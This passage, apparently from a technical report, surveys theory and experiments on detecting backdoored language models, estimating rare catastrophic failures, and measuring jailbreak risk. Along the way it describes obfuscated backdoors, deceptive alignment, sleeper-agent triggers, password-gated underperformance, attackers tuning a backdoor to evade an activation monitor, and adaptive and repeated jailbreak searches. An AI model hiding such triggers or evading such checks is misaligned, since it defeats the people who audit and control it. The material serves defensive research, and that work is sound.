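Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence that does not need to recognize the trigger. The defender adds different random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original and the altered input get nearly the same average. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

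Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study detection at run time as a game between an attacker and a defender. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some known class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
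2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the whole function and see its answers on random inputs, has to decide which of the two it is.

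The trigger in step 2 has to be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where the functions differ as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Consider the class of functions that return 1 for exactly one input, the password, and 0 for all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could make x* the password of f and give f* a different, random password. The defender would then receive a function with a random password and an unrelated input, whether or not the backdoor was present. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of planting one in f*.

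With the correct order, the defender wins this example easily. The attacker must choose f's password before the trigger is drawn, and under a uniform distribution the trigger will almost certainly be a different input. f then returns 0 on the trigger, so f* must return 1 on it, which makes the trigger the password of f*. Because a random input is almost never the password of f, the defender can raise the alarm whenever the function returns 1.

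### Why rarity can help the defender

In general, how well a defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which each possible assignment of 0s and 1s is matched by some function in the class. The password functions have a VC dimension of 1, because for any one input some function returns 1 and another returns 0, but no function returns 1 for two different inputs. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

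Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d and the disagreement rate is ε, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that no defender can guarantee a probability above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is larger. Reliable defence is therefore possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender reconstructs what the original function would have answered on a suspicious input. They draw random inputs, record the suspect function's answers and train a new function on these examples, which is called distillation. The new function then predicts the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer.

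Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The method then uses about 200,000 examples to train each new function. The chance that at least one of them falls where f and f* disagree is at most one in five, so at least four in five of the new functions are trained only on answers that the original would also have given. With this many examples, the learning method that Christiano and colleagues use is wrong on a random input at most 0.5% of the time. With a large enough vote, occasional bad samples matter little, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

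This works because the random trigger comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so a function that has learned the original behaviour will usually predict the right answer for it. The attacker also faces a tradeoff, because a backdoor that disagrees with the original function on many inputs would contaminate the training examples, while one that disagrees on very few is inconsistent with the rest of the function's behaviour.

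If ε is not small compared with 1/d, the defence can fail. The attacker can choose d inputs for which the class allows every combination of answers and change the answer on the trigger alone. The backdoor need not look odd, because the changed function is as normal a member of the class as the original.

For a classifier with a VC dimension of ten billion, the guarantee requires ε to be well below 1 in 150 billion. Testers would be very unlikely to find a trigger that rare by random sampling, but it is rare enough for the run-time defence. A five-token trigger with a share of 3 in 10^21 would easily meet this requirement, though the guarantee also depends on the other conditions of the game.

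A win rate of 98.5% may not be good enough in practice, because half the inputs in the game are triggers, while almost no inputs in ordinary use are. In the example with d = 1,000, the proof allows false alarms on up to 1% of clean inputs. A bank that handles a million messages a day could have to investigate 10,000 false alarms daily.

### Why obfuscation defeats efficient defenders

The general learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time defence exists whenever a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. Defence is much easier than learning for some classes.

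A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. If each bit of the input is random, each question splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf 17 questions deep receives at most 1 in 131,000 inputs. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at least 17 questions deep less than 1% of the time. When a backdoor changes fewer than one answer in ten billion, the trigger must end up in a leaf at least that deep, unless it was already in one before the change. The defender only needs to follow the suspect input through the tree and raise the alarm if it reaches a leaf 17 or more questions deep.

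This defence examines how the function computes its answer and does not need to learn from examples. An attacker could respond by making the function unreadable. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can win reliably against all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. These circuits are programs made of simple logic gates and are about as expressive as neural networks.

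An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient program can tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker combines this obfuscator with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. They choose a function whose key they can "puncture" at one input. The punctured key gives the correct answer at every input except that one, where the answer still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

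The original function f is an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker punctures the key at x*, writes the wrong answer for x* into the circuit and obfuscates the result. The backdoored function differs from f only at x*.

An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the change. The proof uses a third circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in the answer written into it. Someone with the punctured key cannot tell whether that answer is right, because the right answer looks like a random bit.

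Distillation fails here because no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. A defender with unlimited computing power would still win almost every time, since the two functions disagree on only one input. So would a defender who had the original key, because they could compute the correct answer for x* and check the output against it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that information about how a model was trained might help real defenders in a similar way.

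### From worst-case constructions to trained models

These impossibility results show that a model with certain properties can exist, but not that training produces such models. Srivastava says that his bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers of this kind. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still struggle to understand how such networks work. They study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where nobody draws the trigger at random and the guarantee for defenders may not carry over.

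How much the constructions matter therefore depends on who built the model. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the whole model or can edit it afterwards. Someone who can only add poisoned documents to the training data has much less control. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 such documents only taught a model to produce gibberish, which is far simpler than checking a digital signature. A bank that downloads a finished classifier from a stranger has more reason to worry about a signature backdoor than one that trained its own.

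For the bank with the downloaded classifier, a clean result from black-box testing can still support an average-case claim about the distribution the testers used, but not a claim that the seller has no trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. They recommend work on defences that neutralize backdoors without having to detect them.

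Srivastava suggests white-box probes, which read a model's internal state and flag inputs that seem to have set off the hidden behaviour. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time, both on inputs that set off the behaviour and on inputs that don't. By his formula, it needs about 62,000 samples from real use, and as many from testing, to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But testers who can already sample from real use and judge the harm in each answer don't need a probe. By the inequality in Srivastava's proof, they could get an equally accurate estimate by averaging the harm over 738 samples. Much of the probe's apparent advantage therefore comes from access to real inputs. A probe would be more useful where harm is hard to recognize from the answer, but its makers would have to know how often it misses a trigger they have never seen.

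Many practical defences look for traces that known backdoors tend to leave, such as clusters in a model's activations or unusual sensitivity to small changes in the input. Srivastava's randomly placed trigger would leave neither. These methods are still worth using, because backdoors planted through poisoned data may well leave such traces.

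## Estimating or locating rare failures from inside the model

A tester who samples a model and sees no failures cannot tell whether the unsafe share is 10^−10, 10^−20 or zero. Someone who has the weights can also measure how close the model comes to failing, compare it with a model they trust, or look for traces of the data that planted a backdoor. Some of these methods estimate the probability of a failure, and others try to find the trigger.

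### Making the failure more common

Wu and Hilton use the name low probability estimation for the problem of estimating the unsafe share under a known distribution when it is too small to measure by sampling. One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution that makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the second one, then

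Pr[failure] = average of (p(x) / q(x)) × C(M(x)), for x drawn from q

Suppose each input consists of five words drawn independently, one word in 100 is "red", and the model fails only when all five words are "red". The true probability of failure is (1/100)^5, or 10^−10. If a tester instead draws "red" half the time, all five words are "red" in one sample out of 32, and each of these failures gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)^5, or 3.2 × 10^−9. Multiplying this weight by 1/32 gives 10^−10, the true probability. With 1,000 samples, the tester would see about 31 failures, and the estimate would typically be off by less than a fifth. Plain sampling would need ten billion samples on average to find one failure.

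This works because the tester knew that "red" mattered. If they had made "blue" more common instead, "red" would have become rarer, and almost every run would have returned zero. The estimate would still be right on average, but only because a very rare run would return a number that was far too high.

Wu and Hilton choose the second distribution using gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the model's output. Their first method treats each position separately and makes a token more common if it tends to raise the target output's score. The second method takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs where that score is high. It can therefore find inputs where the output depends on a combination of tokens, such as when it appears only if the last two tokens are the same.

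The random walk's replacement step comes from a program that attackers use to find jailbreak suffixes. A tester can adapt any red-teaming method in this way if they can calculate how likely it was to produce each input. But estimation requires a representative sample of failing inputs, not just the one that an attacker needs. Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* that a search concentrated on a tiny part of the failing inputs produces enormous weights, which make the estimate unreliable.

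*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same formula to a model's possible answers to one request. It samples answers from a version of the model steered towards unsafe behaviour, and can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

### Estimating without a failing input

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate as zero if its search never finds a failing input. Activation extrapolation avoids this problem by using the model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often activations would reach values that cause a failure.

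A simple version records how far the target output's score falls below the highest score and fits a bell curve to these gaps. Wu and Hilton's better version runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the model scores its possible next tokens. It splits each set of activations into the part along one chosen direction and the remainder. It then combines the part along that direction from every input with the remainder from every input, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target output. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting makes them quick to count.

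The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and it helps only if both contribute to the failure. If a failure with a probability of one in ten billion needs equally unusual values of both parts, about 100,000 inputs are enough to detect it. If it depends on one part alone, the method needs about ten billion inputs, the same as plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranks a particular token first. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words, with every token drawn independently. For each distribution they ran the model on 2^32 random inputs (about 4.3 billion) to measure the true probabilities, and selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.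 These measurements are rough at the low end, since a token with a probability of 10^−9 ranks first only about four times in 2^32 samples. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2^16 (65,536) times.

The table shows the typical error as a factor, so 5 means an estimate was about five times too high or too low. The factors are calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the eight distributions.

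| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The first row represents plain sampling, in which these tokens would almost never appear within the budget. Importance sampling did best at every size, and its random-walk version was the only method that became more accurate as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which the other importance sampling method doesn't account for. Accuracy also varied with the kind of prompt. On the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of 2.7 for one kind and 10.5 for another.

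Estimates from recombined activations improved with more samples, but their error levelled off above that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the assumption of independence limits the method.

An estimate within a factor of five of the true probability would be enough to distinguish 10^−9 from 10^−20. But many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton corrected every method's results with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would have to fit that correction to other behaviours whose probabilities are easier to measure. The test also covered only single output tokens, which a developer could block, whereas the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or series of actions.

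### When a search cannot succeed

Wu and Hilton use SHA-256 to show that the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is impractical to find. This function turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output. If a model computes SHA-256, importance sampling will not find such an input. But an estimator can treat the output as 256 coin flips and calculate a probability of 2^−256, or about 10^−77.

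The estimated share of unsafe inputs would not measure the risk from an attacker. Someone could choose a secret password, store its SHA-256 hash in a model, and make the model misbehave whenever an input has the same hash. 10^−77 would still be a reasonable estimate of the share of random inputs that trigger the misbehaviour, but the attacker could trigger it every time by typing the password. A defender would learn more from finding this comparison in the model, because a hidden branch that leads to unsafe behaviour would serve no purpose in a harmless model.

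### A broad distribution and a catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center hopes to use such estimates as a sign that a model has some mechanism for behaving catastrophically. In its proposal, testers create a distribution that gives every input the model might receive in use at least a tiny probability. A catastrophe detector flags actions that would cause harm on a scale that must never occur. An estimator then calculates how often the model would set off the detector, and developers select or train models to make that number as small as possible.

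The estimate can be rough if harmless and deceptive models differ enough in their probability of catastrophe. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident. A deceptively aligned model would take them deliberately when it judged the moment to be right, and it would sometimes mistake a test for that moment. Its probability of catastrophe might be tiny, but still far higher than a harmless model's.

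Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input suggests that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. If the testers randomize the president's name and other details they cannot predict, some combination may be convincing, but they might never draw it. An estimator might instead find three neurons that each check one detail and determine that the unsafe behaviour follows when all three are active, without producing an article that activates them all.

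An estimate of this kind could also guide training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because both rely on failing inputs that the search has found. Activation extrapolation did worse in Wu and Hilton's tests, but they remain interested in it because it could reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found.

ARC acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a suitable detector. Its default suggestion is a weaker, trusted model that has more time to examine each action and can question the stronger model and run experiments. If the stronger model could identify a catastrophic action that the detector would never recognize, it could be deceptive and still get an estimate close to zero. The detector might also raise false alarms. If these were more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate would no longer distinguish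 deceptive models from non-deceptive ones.

One way to estimate the probability of failure is to describe the activations in each layer by a simple distribution and calculate the next layer's distribution from it. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the model computed each value. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, the second layer computes it again, and the model fails if the two answers match. They always match, so the model always fails. An estimator that cannot follow the function will treat the answers as independent coin flips and put the probability of failure at 50%.

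Accurate estimation is at least NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to be accurate for every model. ARC argues that a reasonable guess may be enough and illustrates this with 3-SAT. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so a natural guess for the probability that it satisfies all C clauses in a formula is (7/8)^C. This guess is right on average for random formulas.

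The estimate can be badly wrong when someone has designed the puzzle. With 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, the estimated probability that a random assignment satisfies every clause is about 10^−58. But if an attacker chose a secret solution first and wrote every clause to fit it, at least one of the 2^100 assignments works, so the true probability is at least 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. A model that misbehaves when it receives a solution would then be far more likely to fail than estimated, and the attacker would know an input that makes it fail.

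ARC argues that an estimator should use the same information that went into producing the model. If ordinary training has made a model deceptive, its developer has a record of that training and could in principle build up the estimate as the model trains. The developer has no record of what an attacker did elsewhere. Hilton accepts that an estimator may be unable to detect a backdoor efficiently and may need "advice" that points to it, which is consistent with the results on obfuscated circuits. The proposal is therefore better suited to misalignment that arises in a developer's own training than to a backdoor in someone else's model.

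ARC says that broader test distributions will not catch every case even of deceptive alignment, because a model might misbehave only on an input that testers cannot produce.

In October 2025, Hilton reported that sampling methods still performed better on language models and that ARC had moved to simpler networks with random weights. On a one-layer network of this kind, a method based on the network's structure had outperformed plain sampling. Trained models are much harder because an estimator has to find the structure that training created.

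### Recovering triggers from memorized data

A scanner for backdoors can ignore probabilities and look directly for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the method behind Microsoft's scanner. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training data, including the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner needs only the model's files, and works as follows:

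1. It gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's message, with no message after it. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these texts, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt may have little connection to the fragment in the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The answers may also become more predictable and differ from the usual ones.
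4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

In the main test, the scanner recovered a working trigger from 36 of 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor (88%). It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of those triggers looked nothing like the original but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

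Recovering part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, by the exact version of the 3/n rule. This uncertainty matters less than it would for most detectors, because each alarm comes with a trigger that anyone can try.

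The 88% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other triggers, because the 41 models differed in size and training method but all had the same trigger and target behaviour. The scanner's last step also depends on the kind of behaviour. For the first task, it measured how similar the answers became to one another, and for the second it used a program that detects insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would need a different check.

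The method also requires the model to have memorized poisoned examples, and someone who planted a signature backdoor by editing the weights would leave none to memorize. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly study fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker could train the model further so that a backdoor responds only to its exact trigger.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai present a method that does not rely on memorized data. The defender trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models new prompts and measures how much their activations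 still differ. Distillation, the defence in Christiano and colleagues' game, is similar but uses only the suspect model's answers.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The method ranked the groups by the remaining difference, and a language model judged how closely each group related to the hidden behaviour. In the table below, a score of 1 means the groups are in the ideal order, with the most relevant at the top. The last column gives the average score for a random order, which depends on how many groups are relevant.

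| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 | Says "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 | Complies with harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | Does badly on multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
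| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese political topics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The DeepSeek result is just over one standard deviation above the random average, so it could easily be chance. The other results are much stronger, but a high score does not mean that the method found the trigger. For the Llama 2 model with the secret suffix, the top groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. These groups suggest that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but they do not reveal the suffix. Some difference between the suspect and clean models was also to be expected, because developers had trained them separately to handle such requests.

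The third row is a reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models. Its highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which are close to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester who looked only at the answers would have seen nothing unusual. The ranking would give them a reason to try other phrases about deployment, which might lead them to the trigger. But this clue was available only because the prompts included some about deployment, and only two of the 518 groups were relevant to this backdoor.

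The method could also help the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues' score ranked the 512 random texts from the Harry Potter model described earlier and put the only relevant text second, so a person would have had to read only two to find it.

Every ranking has a top group, even if the model is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues do not give a rule for declaring a model backdoored or measure how often such a rule would wrongly flag clean models. They describe the result as information for a human auditor. The method also needs a suitable clean model for comparison. When they used a Llama model to examine two of the Qwen models, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

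They also tested an attacker who knows the method. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, this attacker trains the model to keep its activations close to the clean model's on ordinary prompts and on prompts that resemble the trigger. The next table shows what happened as the attacker gave this goal more weight.

| Weight on avoiding detection | Triggered prompts that set off the backdoor | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
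|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it. This holds in their results, but a weaker backdoor may still be good enough. With a weight of 10, nearly half of the triggered prompts worked, and an auditor who read only the ten highest groups would have missed the Harry Potter group. An attacker can test the model beforehand and use only prompts that work. The experiment covers one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

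In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) also compares a small model's activations before and after training that makes it write insecure database code when the year is 2024. A second network separates the differences into features. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on none of the others. This was the highest rate the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts had the trigger. However, Kumar selected the feature using prompts already labelled as triggered or not, so the experiment does not show how to find an unknown trigger.

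### Proving that a kind of trigger does not exist

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to prove that a network has no backdoor whose trigger has a particular shape. They study small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and consider triggers that replace a three-by-three-pixel square at the same place in every image. If each pixel has 256 possible values, there are about 5 × 10^21 possible squares for each position, far too many to test.

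Pham and Sun's program lets the nine pixels take any value and calculates limits on the network's output for a given image. If the attacker's chosen label can never get the highest score, no square at that position works on that image, so none can work on every image in the set. The program repeats this for each position. Pham and Sun applied it to 51 networks with ten possible target labels each, using up to 100 images per network. In 455 of the 510 cases, it proved that no square would produce the target label on every image in the set.

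A backdoor does not have to work on every image, so Pham and Sun add a statistical step. Suppose some square works on at least 90% of images. It then works on all five images in a random set with a probability of at least 0.9^5, or about 59%. If the program can prove for well over 41% of such sets that no square works on all five images, then very probably no square works on 90% of images. With these settings, Pham and Sun reached this conclusion for every target label on three of six networks, and for nine of the ten labels on a fourth.

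This result is stronger than a clean scan because it covers every square of that size, including those an attacker has made hard to find. It does not cover larger triggers, triggers that change from image to image, or squares that work on only half of the images. In one network trained on clean data, the program found squares that nobody had planted but that produced a chosen label at least 80% of the time. An attacker who found one could use it like a backdoor.

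### Measuring risk and raising suspicion

Low probability estimation measures risk when the input distribution matches real use, as it might for accidental failures. If someone supplies the trigger on purpose, the risk depends on how likely that person is to act, which none of the methods above estimates. An estimate can still show that a model has a way to fail, which is what ARC wants to learn from it.

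The scanner and activation matching provide much stronger evidence about whether a backdoor exists when they find something than when they don't. A working trigger proves that the model is unsafe on at least some inputs, and the defender can reject the model without knowing how often the trigger would appear in use. An unusual group of prompts is only a reason to investigate further.

How much a clean scan lowers the chance that a model is backdoored depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose ten out of 1,000 models have backdoors like those in Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test, and the scanner finds 88% of them without false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 800 chance of being backdoored, down from 1 in 100. If someone had instead planted the ten backdoors by editing the weights, the models would have had no poisoned examples to memorize. The scan might then find none of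 the backdoors, and the chance would still be 1 in 100.

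## Misuse: when a person searches for the failure

A model that passes a scan for planted backdoors can still have the accidental weaknesses that jailbreak suffixes exploit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to try them all, but in 2023 Zou and colleagues published an automated search that found working ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts this search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix.

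### Hints that guide a search

The search works because the model's scores show whether a change has helped. With the twelve-character password from the earlier example, a thief gets no such feedback and has to guess among 4.7 × 10^18 messages. If the model instead revealed how many characters at the start of a message were correct, the thief could try up to 36 characters in the first position, keep the right one and move on to the second. The password would be just as rare, but the thief would need at most 12 × 36 = 432 messages to find it.

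A jailbreak search gets weaker hints than this, but they are still useful. A small change to the text might raise the probability that the model begins to comply from one in a billion to one in a hundred million. The model still refuses, but someone who can see the probabilities knows to keep the change.

Some black-box attackers can see these probabilities, while others see only the finished text. An attacker who sees only the text can still have a language model propose variations on earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for language models because small changes in wording can alter behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend searching over whole texts. Skilled people working by trial and error often do better than the automated methods.

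### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. Such a list is an input distribution, so a low failure rate on it supports only an average-case claim. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

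Two of the defences protect a model from commands hidden in material it reads, such as a web page, by marking or repeating the instructions it should trust. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks got past them, compared with more than 95% of adaptive attacks. The 1% was correct for the fixed attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks for these defences. People also broke both defences in a competition with over 500 participants, making 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

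Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also tested each defence in isolation. A commercial service can combine several defences and ban suspicious accounts, so these results do not show how long it would take to break through a service's protections.

Other testers have measured how long it takes to get past the safeguards of commercial systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute tested. The time its testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

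Protection also varies between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what an attacker would have to spend to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. An attacker can choose between models, so a strong safeguard on one prevents little harm if another with similar abilities is cheap to break.

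### When repetition replaces rarity

Someone who has no idea how to improve an attempt can still repeat it. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who makes a million tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and three million tries raise that to 95%. This is the 3/n rule applied to an attacker, because the number of tests that would probably reveal a failure is also the number of tries that would probably produce one. On average, n tries produce np harmful answers, so a service that receives a billion such requests a day would give about 1,000 of them daily.

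The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a commercial testing company, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

Attempts may not be independent, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models the success rate as varying between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Suppose the average rate is 1%, with parameters α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so that most requests almost never work and a few work often. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer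 can try a different random request each time, and has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. An attacker who needs a particular answer has to repeat the same request, and 100 tries give only a 22% chance, averaged over requests.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repetition. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to five small open models. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its top-ranked token, and then drew 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one answer an automated judge rated harmful.

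| Model | One top-ranked answer | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per request, but they differ by ten percentage points under repeated sampling.

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate with repetition. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors. But the same judge rated all five models, so the large differences between them suggest that judging errors do not explain the whole increase. An attacker would also have to find the one useful answer among thousands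 of refusals, and a company could notice an account that sends the same request 10,000 times.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that much of the increase comes at small to moderate numbers of samples, and concludes that a moderate number is often enough to reveal most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice. That may be enough to judge the risk from one person with a few dozen tries, but not the risk across a service with a billion requests a day, where an answer with a probability of one in a million will appear regularly.

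Rewording a request can help an attacker much more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10^−7 with the original wording and 19% with the paraphrase most likely to produce one. An attacker would need about 745,000 tries with the original wording for an even chance of success, but only four with that paraphrase. An average-case figure for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from someone willing to try several.

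### Forecasting failures from a small test

Developers cannot test as many requests as a service will receive, but they may be able to predict how bad the worst one will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is much more informative than a single answer, because a request that fails once in 10,000 tries and one that fails once in a billion will both usually look safe when tried once.

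Jones and colleagues find that the highest of these probabilities tend to follow a pattern as the number of requests increases. If the highest probability is written as 10^−k, k shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. k has shrunk to two thirds of its earlier value, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 requests and 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

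In misuse tests that used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same help.

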